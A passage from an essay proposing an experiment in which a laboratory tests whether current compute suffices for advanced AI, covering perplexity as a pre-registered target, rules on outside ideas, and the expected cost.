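The laboratory would need a target that it couldn't reinterpret later. One candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and is equivalent to its loss. OpenAI published perplexity figures for its models in November 2026 and proposed the measure as a common standard. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi supports this but points out that scores depend on how a model divides text into tokens and that they ignore training after the main run. The first problem is easy to fix by scoring every model on the same new text and dividing its total loss by the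 number of characters. The second is more serious. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.2 was hardly better at predicting text than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, although it was much more useful. The laboratory should therefore also register practical targets, such as blind-marked office assignments.

Such an experiment would need a rule about outside ideas. If its researchers could use everything that larger laboratories published, it would measure only how much compute training takes. To also test whether they could discover the methods themselves, it would have to bar them from using methods that others found after it began, which is hard to enforce. A practical compromise is to record where each idea came from, as METR did for the speedrun, and then retrain the final model without the outside ideas.

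If this group made little progress in five years, that would be better evidence than the failures of small teams that current compute is not enough. People who expect a suitable algorithm to be within reach would have agreed in advance that the group had a good chance of finding it. The result would be more convincing if several independent laboratories tried different approaches, though each laboratory would cost about $370 million.
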